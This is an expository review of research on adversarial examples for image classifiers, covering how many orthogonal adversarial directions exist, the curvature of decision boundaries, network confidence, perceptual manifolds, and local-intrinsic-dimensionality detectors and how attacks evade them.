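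$$\text{minimise} \quad \frac{1}{L(x+\delta_m)} + \kappa\,\|\delta_m\|$$

subject to

$$\max_{j\ne i} f_j(x+\delta_m) > f_i(x+\delta_m), \qquad x+\delta_m \in [0,1]^n, \qquad \delta_k \cdot \delta_m = 0 \;\text{ for all } k<m.$$

Here $L$ is the usual training loss, $f_j$ is the score for class $j$, and $\kappa$ sets how heavily the search penalises length. Paiton and colleagues tuned $\kappa$ by binary search. An exact solution is infeasible for a deep network, so the lengths they found are upper bounds on the true distances.

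This search is a harder test than the 2017 method. In a linear classifier with two classes, the gradient points the same way at every input, so the gradients span a single dimension, as *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) notes. The 2017 method could still count 25 directions, or 2,500 with ten times the budget, because it tilts all of them towards the gradient. The step-by-step search would find only the gradient direction, because a change perpendicular to the gradient doesn't change the difference between the two scores. With ten classes and perfectly flat boundaries, it could find at most nine directions, one for each rival class, if the pixel limits had no effect. A much larger number would mean that the boundaries bend.

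The main test used 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, and an ordinarily trained ResNet-50, a common convolutional network. Paiton and colleagues found 50 orthogonal adversarial directions for every image and stopped there because of the computation required, so the true number could be much larger.

The table gives the network's accuracy under perturbations of three lengths. The last column, calculated from the published accuracies, shows how many of the first ten directions, on average, cause an error within that length.

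| L2 length | Accuracy along direction 1 | Accuracy along direction 10 | Successful directions among the first ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51.43% | 83.82% | about 2 |
| 0.25 | 1.91% | 10.48% | 9.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 10 |

The published percentages are scaled to the network's test-set accuracy, so 95.25% represents all 100 images, which were all classified correctly at the start. On this scale, 1.91% means that two images kept their correct label, and 10.48% means that eleven did. A length of 0.25 is half the usual L2 budget of 0.5. At the full budget, every image had at least ten orthogonal adversarial directions.

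The distance to the boundary grew fastest over the first few directions and slowly after that, and it never grew in proportion to the number of directions. The perturbations became noticeable only beyond about the fiftieth direction. A second, larger architecture gave similar results, while adversarially trained versions of both networks had more distant boundaries.

In each subspace, Paiton and colleagues also drew 100 random mixtures of the directions they had found, with positive and negative weights equally likely, and followed each mixture outwards until the label changed. The distance to the decision boundary usually varied smoothly from one direction to another, but for some images the boundary was much farther away between the original directions than along any of them.

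Paiton and colleagues excluded up to 60% of the random directions from these distances because the boundary in those directions lay outside the range of valid pixel values. This favours nearby boundaries and makes the average distance look shorter. A fairly flat boundary would lead to many such exclusions, because half of all directions point away from it. The evidence for CIFAR-10 therefore supports many separate adversarial directions per image, but it does not show that the entire span of those directions is adversarial.

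The result for MNIST was weaker. The search found fewer than 30 directions for more than 95% of 500 digits. A change of length 2 along direction 1 cut an ordinary network's accuracy from 98.59% to 1.77%, while the same change along direction 5 left it at 83.54%. When Paiton and colleagues sampled six-dimensional subspaces, the decision boundary lay outside the valid pixel range for about 90% of the random directions. Most of the adversarial digits they found lay in thin regions between the boundary and the edge of that range.

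The figure of 44.28 also comes from MNIST. The two MNIST results don't contradict each other, because they came from different networks and search rules. But the case for many separate directions, rather than many vectors tilted towards one gradient, is much stronger for colour photographs than for digits.

### How the boundary bends

The 50 directions around each photograph suggest that the boundary bends, and Paiton and colleagues measured how much. A surface can curve differently in different directions. For example, a cylinder is straight along its length and curved around its circumference, and a saddle curves upwards from front to back and downwards from side to side. To describe the boundary at one point, researchers find the direction along the surface in which it curves most, then the direction of greatest curvature perpendicular to the first, and so on. The curvatures in these directions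 are called the principal curvatures. A boundary in an $n$-dimensional space has $n-1$ of them, or 3,071 for CIFAR-10.

The standard calculation starts from the difference between two class scores, $F = f_i - f_j$, which is zero on the boundary. The principal curvatures are, up to sign, eigenvalues of the matrix

$$\frac{P H P}{\|\nabla F\|}, \qquad P = I - \nu\nu^{\top}, \qquad \nu = \frac{\nabla F}{\|\nabla F\|}.$$

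The matrix $H$ holds the second derivatives of $F$, and $P$ removes any component along $\nu$, the direction perpendicular to the boundary. Paiton and colleagues derived a different procedure that treats a small piece of the boundary as the graph of a function with one fewer variable. Both methods need second derivatives. In a network of rectified linear units, these are zero wherever they exist, so the researchers trained networks with a smooth activation function instead.

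In an analysis of 50 images with ten adversarial directions each, every boundary point had both positive and negative principal curvatures, so the boundary is saddle-shaped there. The boundary curved considerably more along the adversarial directions than along randomly chosen ones. This is consistent with the argument that a flat boundary could not have produced so many perpendicular adversarial directions.

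In ordinary networks, the average curvature near these points tended to be negative, which in Paiton and colleagues' convention means that the boundary bends away from the image. Fawzi and colleagues also reported a bias towards negative curvature in 2017, but the two papers' printed curvature formulas have opposite signs, so "negative" may not mean the same kind of bending in both.

Paiton and colleagues argue that earlier curvature formulas are wrong, including one that Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016) used in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*. They tested the formulas on spheres, where every principal curvature should equal one divided by the radius $r$. They report that the Poole formula, at a radius of 0.1, has average errors of 5.0 in two dimensions, 2.0 in five and 1.0 in ten. In all nine cases they tried, the error equals $1/(nr)$, where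 $n$ is the number of dimensions.

An extra zero eigenvalue explains this pattern. The formula produces an $n \times n$ matrix, and on a sphere $n-1$ of its eigenvalues are exactly $1/r$. The remaining eigenvalue belongs to the direction that $P$ removes, so it is always zero and isn't a principal curvature. Averaging the differences from $1/r$ over all $n$ eigenvalues therefore gives an error of $1/(nr)$. Poole and colleagues state that there are only $n-1$ principal curvatures, and their formula passes the test once the extra zero is discarded. The test therefore gives no reason to doubt their finding that some principal curvatures grow exponentially with depth in networks with random weights.

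The criticism applies more strongly to a formula in Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 doctoral thesis, which does not scale the gradient to length one in $P$. In the sphere test, the formula's average error reached about 150,000, where the correct curvature was 0.1. Fawzi and colleagues printed the same expression for $P$ in 2017, though their code may have included the scaling. Even if it didn't, the mistake would affect only the components along $\nu$. It could badly distort the largest and smallest eigenvalues, but each of the others would stay between the correct values ranked just above and just below it. Their main finding, that the boundary near an image is almost flat in most directions, would still hold. Paiton and colleagues also acknowledge that the earlier studies may have computed the right values for their own cases.

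### The count depends on the budget

Both methods find more directions when the attacker may make larger changes. In the CIFAR-10 table, the average number of successful directions among the first ten rises from about two to all ten as the length grows from 0.1 to 0.5. If the linear approximation held exactly, the 2017 average of 44.28 directions at a budget of 5 would fall to about 11 at a budget of 2.5 and rise to about 177 at a budget of 10.

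Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, tested the trade-off between budget and dimension on real networks. They ran projected gradient descent on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, confined each attack to a random subspace of dimension $m$ within the full $d$ dimensions, and measured how often it succeeded. For an L2 budget $\varepsilon$, the success rate depended almost entirely on $\varepsilon\sqrt{m/d}$. The law for distances to the boundary contains the same combination, but here it applies to the share of images that a network gets wrong.

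For an L-infinity budget, the success rate depended on $\varepsilon m/d$ instead. This fits the linear argument, in which the total effect is proportional to the number of values the attacker can change. An attacker who can change only a quarter of the values therefore needs twice the L2 budget, or four times the L-infinity budget, to do as well as one who can change them all. Godfrey and colleagues found the same relationships for smaller networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Success fell substantially only when the attacker controlled less than about 10% of the dimensions.

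A count of adversarial directions is therefore meaningful only with its budget and norm, and even then, counts from different datasets are hard to compare. The count also doesn't show how many separate weaknesses a network has. If a defence could remove the component of every perturbation that lies along the gradient, it would disable all 44 of the 2017 directions at once in a linear model, because each works only through that component. In the 2026 search, removing the component along the first direction would leave the other 49 unchanged, because they are perpendicular to it.

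## Is the network unsure of itself in these regions?

The network is usually confident in these regions. An attacker who stops as soon as the label changes ends where the two leading classes are nearly tied, but one who uses the rest of the perturbation budget normally ends with a confident wrong answer. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf measured this on an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018). The network's average confidence was 94.9% on test images and 100.0%, after rounding, on adversarial versions of them. When they compared test images with adversarial ones, the test image had the higher confidence only about 3% of the time. A rule that discards the least confident answers would therefore discard genuine images first. Their L-infinity budget of 0.1 was about three times the usual 8/255,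 which gave the attack more room to raise the network's confidence.

### Confidence, distance and density

Discussions of adversarial examples often merge low confidence with two other properties, closeness to a decision boundary and a shortage of training data nearby. With two classes and a gap of $g$ between the winning logit and the losing one, the confidence is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-g}}$$

On the boundary, $g$ is zero and the network's confidence is 50%. The smallest successful perturbation ends just past the boundary, so confidence in the wrong class is barely above 50% there. Where the wrong class's logit leads by 5, confidence in that class is 99.3%.

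Suppose the correct class leads by 5 at some image, the boundary is 0.25 away in L2 distance, and the lead shrinks at a steady rate. Confidence is then below 90% only within about 0.11 of the boundary on either side. An attacker who moves straight toward the boundary and uses the full budget of 0.5 crosses this band and ends with the wrong class leading by 5. If the user rejected every answer with confidence below 90%, the attacker would need a perturbation of about 0.36 instead of 0.25, still well within the budget.

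Confidence is also a poor measure of an image's distance from the decision boundary. Multiplying both logits by ten everywhere doesn't move the boundary, so every image stays the same distance from it. But a gap of 0.5 between the logits becomes a gap of 5, which raises the confidence from 62% to about 99%.

Density depends on the training set, which doesn't appear in the softmax formula. A scrawled digit halfway between a 4 and a 9 may have many close neighbours in the training set and still get low confidence, because some of those neighbours are labelled 4 and others 9. Conversely, *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (2018) notes that "fooling images", patterns that look like nothing in particular, are far from all training data by any reasonable measure but still receive confident predictions.

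Other measures of uncertainty come closer to measuring the density of training data around an input. *Likelihood-ratio-based confidence intervals for neural networks* (2023) describes an interval that is wider the more a network's prediction at an input could change without making its predictions on the training data much worse. Two adversarial images that the network misclassified had much wider intervals than ordinary images. The paper attributes this to the training data hardly constraining the network's predictions on such images, but two images are too few to establish a pattern.

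### Confidence far from the data

Hein and colleagues proved that networks of rectified linear units become arbitrarily confident far from the data in almost every direction. The proof uses the fact that such a network divides the input space into finitely many convex, flat-sided cells, and its logits are linear within each cell. Multiplying an input $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$ moves it outwards along a straight line. The line cannot re-enter a cell it has left, because the cells are convex. Since there are finitely many of them, the line must eventually enter one and stay there.

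In that last cell, the logit of class $k$ is $\alpha\, v_k \cdot x + a_k$, where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are fixed. If $k$ is the class with the largest $v_k \cdot x$, its confidence is

$$\frac{1}{1+\sum_{l \ne k} e^{\alpha (v_l - v_k)\cdot x \,+\, a_l - a_k}}.$$

Every $(v_l - v_k)\cdot x$ is negative, so the exponentials shrink to zero as $\alpha$ grows and the confidence approaches one. The proof requires that no two classes share the same $v$ in the cell, a condition Hein and colleagues consider very weak. Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common correction for overconfidence, only slows this rise in confidence.

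The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values cannot grow without limit. Hein and colleagues therefore scaled up images of random static until a CIFAR-10 network was 99.9% confident, which required a median scaling factor of 8.1, and then moved the pixel values back into the valid range. The network's confidence was still above 95% on 99.9% of the resulting images.

The softmax function alone doesn't cause this high confidence. Hein and colleagues proved the opposite result for radial basis function networks, whose scores are sums of bumps centred on the training points. Far from the data, all the bumps fade to zero and every class gets nearly the same probability.

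They also trained ordinary architectures to give all classes equal probability on noise images. An attack searched near each noise image for the one the network classified most confidently, and the training included those images too. This also lowered confidence on adversarial photographs, which were not part of the training. On CIFAR-10, average confidence on adversarial photographs fell from 100.0% to 63.3%, with no loss of accuracy on normal test images. But confidence separated test images from adversarial ones no better than chance. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the average fell to 36.9%, and when a test image was compared with an adversarial one, the test image had the higher confidence 78% of the time.

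Adversarial examples lie close to ordinary images, so a theorem about distant inputs cannot explain them by itself. But both kinds of input share a mechanism, in which the gap between two logits keeps growing as the input moves in one direction.

### Blind spots in adversarially trained networks

If sparse training data cause the problem, a network should be weakest where it has seen the fewest examples, even after adversarial training. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested this in *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, using networks that Mądry and colleagues had trained. They measured the average distance from each test image to its five nearest training images, comparing a trained network's internal features rather than pixels. Attacks succeeded more often on CIFAR-10 images that were farther from the training set, but this correlation could have other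 causes.

For a more direct test, Zhang and colleagues made new starting images by changing the contrast and brightness of MNIST digits. Pixel values ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, and each value $x$ became $\alpha x + \beta$. The altered digits were easy to read, and the network classified between 98.1% and 98.5% of them correctly, compared with 98.2% of the originals. They called such an image a blind spot if a small perturbation then caused an error. To keep the test fair, they shrank the perturbation budget in proportion to the contrast.

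The table gives the success rates under this stricter budget. The third and fifth columns are calculated from the settings, on a scale from 0 (blank paper) to 1 (full ink).

| $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Blank paper becomes | Budget | Highest value an attacker can give a blank pixel | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 9.70% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 15.20% |
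| 0.8 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 52.30% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 82.45% |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 82.50% |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 95.45% |
| 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 99.95% |

The success rate rises steadily with the values in the fifth column. The budget during adversarial training was 0.30, so blank pixels never went above that value. The network's resistance collapses once an attacker can push them a few hundredths higher. Changes to the inked pixels cannot explain this. In the fifth row, for instance, full ink is still 1.0, and the attacker can lower it only to 0.73, which is within the range that training covered.

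This suggests a narrower explanation than low density. Zhang and colleagues themselves found that the altered digits were hardly any farther from the training set in feature space than the originals, a difference too small for a detector to rely on. The experiment shows that robustness can disappear just outside the training conditions while accuracy stays the same, but it is weaker evidence that a general shortage of nearby training data is the cause.

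### Where retrained networks disagree

Shu, Xi and Kamhoua (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples Through Deep Neural Network's Classification Boundary and Uncertainty Regions*, use "uncertainty" in yet another sense. They train several networks with the same architecture on the same data, changing only the random seed. An uncertainty region is a connected set of inputs on which at least two of these networks give different labels, though each network may be fully confident there. The phrase is easy to confuse with the uncertain regions in *Localized Uncertainty Attacks* (2021), which are parts of a picture that an attacker chooses to alter.

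Shu and colleagues trained ten small convolutional networks on MNIST, attacked one of them with six methods, and recorded how much each pixel varied among the adversarial images from each method. They kept the pixels that varied most, which gave them a box of possible images, and drew 1,000 samples from each box. They report results for a single handwritten 1:

- In the box from the fast gradient sign method, the attacked network misclassified 91.5% of the samples, and the other nine networks classified all of them correctly.
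- In the box from an attack by Carlini and Wagner, the attacked network was right on every sample, while one of the others was wrong on every sample.
- In the box from an attack that sets individual pixels to black or white, all ten networks made errors, at rates between 48% and 97%.

Disagreement between networks can expose some adversarial images, and Shu and colleagues suggest sending these images to a person or another classifier. They acknowledge that the method fails when all the networks make the same mistake.

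They also conjecture that these regions are lower-dimensional "cracks" with zero probability, and that the classifier is discontinuous at their edges. But the logits of the networks they used are continuous. If a wrong class leads by any positive amount at some image, it also leads throughout a small ball around that image, so the region has full dimension and positive volume. Only the label changes abruptly at the edge, as it does at every decision boundary. The boxes have fewer dimensions than the input space because Shu and colleagues held the remaining pixels fixed.

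### Perceptual manifolds

A March 2026 paper proposes that adversarial examples exist because the regions of high confidence are enormous. It defines a network's perceptual manifold for a class $c$ as the set of all images that the network assigns to that class with a confidence above a threshold, usually 90%:

$$\mathrm{PM}_c = \{x \in [0,1]^D : p(c \mid x) > 0.9\}.$$

To sample this set, the researchers started from random static, with each of the $D$ pixel values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They repeatedly moved the image in the direction that raised the log-probability of class $c$ fastest, reset any value that left the valid range, and stopped when the confidence passed the threshold.

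To estimate how many dimensions the samples spread over, they used the participation ratio. It starts from the covariance matrix of the samples, whose eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \ldots, \lambda_D$ are the variances along $D$ perpendicular directions:

$$d_{\mathrm{PR}} = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

If the samples vary equally in 20 directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 20. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) describes the ratio as a soft count, because a direction with very little variance adds almost nothing.

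For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% accuracy and zero robust accuracy, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for natural photographs of a single class. A second estimate, based on each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs. On ImageNet, with a threshold of 80%, the participation ratio was over 130,000 out of 150,528 for an ordinary network and about 20 for photographs.

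The researchers repeated the experiment on CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. With 32 by 32 images, the participation ratio was 2,650 for "a photo of a cat" and 2,652 for "a photo of a truck". With full-size images it exceeded 135,000, and a string of random letters gave practically the same result as a meaningful description. The sampled images looked like static. CLIP's threshold was a similarity of 0.6, so the sampled set leaves out typical photographs of the thing described, which score only about 0.3 against a simple description.

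The researchers then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks of varying robustness. The participation ratio fell as robust accuracy rose, to about 250 for the most robust networks. Only these networks produced recognisable samples. One with a robust accuracy of 71.07% produced images that looked like horses, dogs and deer, whose classes had participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80. Another network, with a robust accuracy of 43.21%, had ratios between 1,397 and 3,016, and its samples looked like static.

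### What the dimension estimates measure

In the strict mathematical sense, every perceptual manifold has the full dimension of the input space. A network's probabilities change continuously, so if its confidence on an image is above 90%, it is also above 90% on every image in some small ball around it. This holds however robust the network is, so the figure of 250 must describe how the samples spread out rather than the dimension of the set in this strict sense.

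The set of images that people would call a cat also has full dimension, because faint noise on a photograph doesn't change what it shows. But such noise barely affects the participation ratio. Adding static with 1% of the photographs' total variance would raise a ratio of 10 only to about 10.2, so faint noise alone doesn't explain the gap between 10 and 3,060. Still, this comparison is between a collection of photographs and every image a network accepts, and people would also accept many cat images that appear in no collection, such as heavily speckled or strangely coloured ones.

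A more serious difficulty is that the samples start as static, which already spreads over all dimensions. As Chun and colleagues show, the participation ratio also depends on the number of samples. For $N$ images of pure static, a short calculation gives

$$d_{\mathrm{PR}} \approx \frac{D}{1 + D/N}.$$

The 2026 estimates used up to a million samples. With a million, the formula gives about 3,063 for CIFAR-10 and about 130,800 for ImageNet. These nearly match the published values for ordinary networks, so the method would return almost the same values if it skipped the network and measured the starting images. CLIP's value of 2,650 is lower, so the search changed those samples enough to alter their spread.

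The choice of start could also produce a very small participation ratio. The ratio was about 3 in an informal reanalysis that started its searches from plain colours instead of static. A plain colour is fixed by three values, so if a search always takes the same route from the same start, only those three values can change where it ends. Because the ratio depends on the start in this way, neither 3 nor 3,060 is a measurement of the whole set.

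An appendix to the 2026 paper reports a partial control in which the search started from natural photographs of other classes instead of static. Distances from the photographs were slightly shorter than those from static, and the two were strongly correlated across networks. This supports the paper's conclusions about distance, but it doesn't test whether the participation ratio would stay high with a different start.

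Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) offer better evidence on that point in *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, because they started from training images. They drew a random flat subspace through an image of one class and searched it for an image that the network would assign to another class with at least 50% confidence. They then found the smallest number of dimensions, $d^*$, at which the search usually succeeded. In three-dimensional space, a random line normally meets a plane, because their dimensions add up to three. Similarly, if a random subspace needs $d^*$ dimensions to meet the target set, the set has an effective dimension of about $D - d^*$, where $D$ is the dimension of the input space (3,072 for CIFAR-10). The effective dimension was above 3,000 for every CIFAR-10 class, so fewer than 72 random directions were enough. Starting points from other distributions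 made no difference.

This effective dimension depends on how wide the target set appears from the starting image. On CIFAR-10, a full-dimensional ball whose radius is a tenth of the distance to its centre would have an effective dimension of only about 31. The result of over 3,000 shows that each class takes up a very wide angle around images of other classes. This agrees with the earlier finding that attacks succeed even in small random subspaces. But the search had no perturbation budget, so the images it found may be far from the starting image.

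Fort and colleagues also found that networks with higher-dimensional class regions coped better with random noise and 15 common kinds of image corruption. In the 2026 results, by contrast, networks with lower-dimensional class regions tended to be more adversarially robust. Both results can be true because they concern different networks and different kinds of robustness, but they rule out a simple rule that robust networks have low-dimensional class regions.

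### Does the size of these regions explain adversarial examples?

The 2026 paper links dimension to vulnerability through a simplified model. It replaces the perceptual manifold with an ellipsoid of $d$ dimensions, placed at random in the $D$-dimensional box of images. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\left\{0,\; \sqrt{\frac{d}{6}} - R\right\}^2,$$

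where $R$ is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's semi-axes. The first term covers the directions in which the ellipsoid has no width. The second measures how far the image lies beyond the ellipsoid's surface in the remaining directions. With semi-axes between 6 and 30, the squared distance fell from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one. Two random images are about 512 apart on the same scale.

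The drop depends as much on the ellipsoid's size as on its dimension. A full-dimensional ellipsoid with $R = 1$ would still be at a squared distance of about 468. The researchers chose their semi-axes to match the estimated volume of an ordinary network's perceptual manifold, but an ellipsoid with those axes has more than $10^{250}$ times the volume of the box of valid images. We therefore can't judge a region's volume from the fact that it spreads in every direction. No image can have a confidence above 90% for two classes, so the classes can't each fill nearly all of image space, contrary to what the paper suggests. With ten classes, the regions above 90% confidence can each occupy at most a tenth of the space on average, and with ImageNet's thousand classes, at most a thousandth.

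The regions can be close without having a large volume, though, and the measured distances don't depend on the ellipsoid. Starting from static, the search moved almost no distance to reach the perceptual manifolds with the highest participation ratios, and a squared distance of about 600 to reach those with the lowest. The paper treats this as a successful prediction, separate from the correlation between dimension and robust accuracy. But the sampling method itself links distance to participation ratio. When the search barely changes the static, the samples keep its spread and the participation ratio stays near the maximum, whereas little of the static can remain once an image has moved farther than the typical distance between two random images.

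Causation could also run in the opposite direction. Adversarial training makes a network respond less to small changes, so the search has to go farther to reach 90% confidence, and the longer search lowers the participation ratio. The fixed threshold adds to this effect because 90% is unusually high for a robust network. Robust networks have only 60% to 70% confidence on the test images they get right, while ordinary networks often have 95% or more on test images. Repeating the comparison with thresholds matched to each network's typical confidence, and with several kinds of starting image, would show how much of the correlation remains.

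## Can adversarial inputs be recognised by their local dimension?

Some attacks produce adversarial inputs with a high local dimension, which makes them recognisable, but adversarial regions do not have this property in general. In *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) estimated local dimension from the spacing of an input's nearest neighbours, because a network's confidence does not reveal which inputs are adversarial. Their detector worked well against the attacks they tried, but within weeks other researchers had found adversarial images that it classified as normal.

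### Estimating dimension from distances

Imagine data points spread evenly over some region, and count the neighbours within a certain distance of one of them. Doubling the distance doubles the count if the points lie along a line. It multiplies the count by four on a flat sheet and by eight in a solid block. In general the count grows as the distance to the power $m$, where $m$ is the dimension. With $N_1$ neighbours within distance $r_1$ and $N_2$ within $r_2$,

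$$m = \frac{\ln(N_2/N_1)}{\ln(r_2/r_1)}.$$

Ten neighbours within a distance of 1 and 320 within a distance of 2 would give a dimension of 5.

Local intrinsic dimensionality is this growth rate very close to a single point. If $F(r)$ is the probability that a random data point lies within distance $r$ of that point, the dimensionality is the limit of $r F'(r)/F(r)$ as $r$ shrinks to zero. It can differ from point to point, unlike the participation ratio, which describes a whole set of samples.

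With a finite dataset, researchers estimate it from the distances $r_1, \ldots, r_k$ to the $k$ nearest neighbours, in increasing order. The maximum-likelihood estimate, the value that makes the observed distances most probable, is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}} = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln\frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}.$$

Suppose the four nearest neighbours are at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4. Dividing each distance by 4, the largest, and taking natural logarithms gives −1.386, −0.693, −0.288 and 0. Their average is −0.592, and the estimate is the negative reciprocal of that average, about 1.7. If the neighbours lie on a line, the true dimension is 1, and the estimate approaches 1 as the number of evenly spaced neighbours grows.

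The estimate depends only on the ratios between distances, so it is high whenever all the neighbours are about equally far away. This is typical of high-dimensional data, but it also happens when a point moves away from low-dimensional data. In the table, the same four neighbours stay on their line while the point moves straight off it.

| Distance moved off the line | Distances to the four neighbours | Estimated dimension |
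|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00, 2.00, 3.00, 4.00 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 4.12, 4.47, 5.00, 5.66 | 5.9 |
| 8 | 8.06, 8.25, 8.54, 8.94 | 17.3 |

The data are one-dimensional in every row.

### The detector and its scores

Ma and colleagues reasoned that a normal image lies on a data manifold of fairly low dimension, and that an attack, which can change every pixel, will probably push the image off the manifold into a region with many more dimensions. They also expected the neighbours of an adversarial image to come from several classes, which together span more dimensions than any one class.

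To test this, they divided normal images into mini-batches of 100 and made two copies of each image, one with an adversarial change and one with random noise of the same size. At every layer of the network, they estimated the local dimension of each version from its 20 or 30 nearest neighbours among the normal images in the batch. For CIFAR-10, this gave 26 estimates per image. They then trained a logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of these estimates, to separate the adversarial copies from the normal and noisy images.

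The table gives the detector's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random normal or noisy one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 50%.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 96.89% | 82.38% | 97.61% |
| Many steps, stopping at the first error | 99.60% | 82.51% | 87.55% |
| Many steps, continuing after the first error | 99.83% | 99.78% | 99.72% |
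| Changing a few pixels at a time | 92.24% | 95.87% | 95.07% |
| Carlini and Wagner's search for the smallest change | 99.24% | 98.94% | 97.60% |

In all 15 cases the detector did better than two earlier measures, separately or combined, though sometimes by less than one percentage point. One measure estimated how densely normal images surround the input, and the other estimated how much the output varied when random parts of the network were switched off. A CIFAR-10 detector trained only on one-step attacks scored between 82% and 93% on the other four kinds of attack. Ma and colleagues took this as a sign that different attacks lead to regions with similar dimensional properties.

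But in their layer-by-layer results for Carlini and Wagner's attack on CIFAR-10, local dimension distinguished adversarial images from the others only in the last few layers, most clearly in the final softmax output, which consists of ten probabilities. It did not distinguish them at the pixels or in the convolutional layers, so the results don't support a claim about regions of the input space.

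### Confident errors pass as normal

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, tested the detector on adversarial images that the network misclassified with high confidence. Their attack did not take the detector into account. With an L-infinity budget of 0.015, about half the usual budget for CIFAR-10, it reduced the network's accuracy to 2%. The detector labelled 97% of the adversarial images normal, compared with 98% of unaltered test images.

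Ma and colleagues tried to defeat their own detector, but their attack failed on at least 95.7% of images. Athalye and colleagues attributed this failure to the attack's search, which could not reliably lower the local dimension. They also noted that Ma's group had intended the measure for studying adversarial examples, not as a defence.

Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, examined the effect of confidence more systematically. Carlini and Wagner's attack has a setting, $\kappa$, for how far the wrong class's logit must lead the others. At $\kappa = 0$ any lead is enough, and this was the setting Ma and colleagues had used. Lu and colleagues trained a separate detector for each of five settings, which gives the detector an unrealistic advantage because it has seen exactly the attack it will face. They also trained one detector on all five settings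 together. These are the CIFAR-10 results:

| $\kappa$ | AUC, trained on this setting | Attacks detected, trained on this setting | Attacks detected, trained on all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.05% | 89.17% | 44.58% |
| 10 | 93.87% | 65.35% | 43.05% |
| 20 | 83.24% | 43.18% | 42.67% |
| 30 | 82.87% | 43.31% | 43.69% |
| 40 | 82.87% | 40.38% | 41.65% |

The last column is the strongest evidence against a common signature, because training on more kinds of adversarial images cut detection at $\kappa = 0$ by half. If all adversarial images had a raised local dimension, the broader training should have helped, or at least done little harm. A likely reason for the drop is that barely successful and confident attacks produce different patterns across the layers, which a single weighted sum cannot capture.

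Lu and colleagues also tested the detector on adversarial images made with a different network. On MNIST, an attack that tends to concentrate its changes on fewer pixels cut the target network's accuracy to under 2% at $\kappa = 40$, and the detector caught only about 31% of the images. The CIFAR-10 transfer results are harder to interpret. The detector flagged just 1% of the transferred images at $\kappa = 0$, but the target network classified 96% of them correctly, so few of the attacks had succeeded.

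### What the estimate responds to

The softmax outputs may explain why confidence matters so much. Most normal images get a probability close to one for a single class, so their outputs form ten tight clusters. An image that only just crosses the boundary between cat and dog gets nearly 50% for each. In a mini-batch of 100, its 20 nearest neighbours are roughly the ten cats and ten dogs, all about 0.7 away. These distances are nearly equal, like those for the point far off the line, so the estimated dimension is very high. An image misclassified with high confidence lies inside the wrong class's cluster, where its neighbours are spaced much as they are for a normal image.

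This can't explain every result, because the detector also scored above 99.7% on the attack that continued after the first error, which usually ends well inside the wrong class. But logistic regression can give any layer a negative weight, so a high score shows only that the values were unusual, and some may have been unusually low.

In *Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Signals Adversarial Perturbations* (2021), Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues derived upper and lower bounds on the local dimension of a perturbed point. Both bounds rise with the size of the perturbation, and so did their estimates of local dimension when they moved 50 MNIST and 50 CIFAR-10 images in the gradient direction. They argue that this justifies using local dimension to detect attacks. However, the bounds depend on distances, not on whether the classifier makes a mistake, so a large harmless change could also raise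 the local dimension.

Weerasinghe and colleagues also found that the gradient attack moved fewer than 1% of the CIFAR-10 images closer to a chosen normal neighbour. Random noise would usually move an image away from that neighbour too, because it is almost perpendicular to the line between them. Ma's noisy images probably looked normal in the final layer because random noise barely changes a network's output.

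The estimate therefore reflects how far an input's internal representation has moved from normal ones, relative to the spacing of its neighbours. It does not measure the dimension of the adversarial region, because Ma and colleagues compared each adversarial image only with normal images and so never sampled that region.

### Learning the measure instead

*Learning To Characterize Adversarial Subspaces* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2019) replaced the formula with a small neural network. The network receives the distance, rank and class label of each of an input's 50 nearest neighbours, whereas the formula does not use the labels.

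Against Carlini and Wagner's attack on a CIFAR-10 ResNet, the learned measure had an AUC of 97.57%, compared with 88.76% for local dimension. On an ImageNet ResNet, local dimension did better, with 72.30% compared with 63.79% for the learned measure. In a harder test, Mao and colleagues trained detectors on a multi-step attack against one network and tested them on two new attacks against another. Local dimension scored 50.0% and 50.2%, no better than guessing, while the learned measure scored 65.1% and 58.8%. Ma's finding that a detector trained on one attack can recognise others therefore doesn't hold in general.

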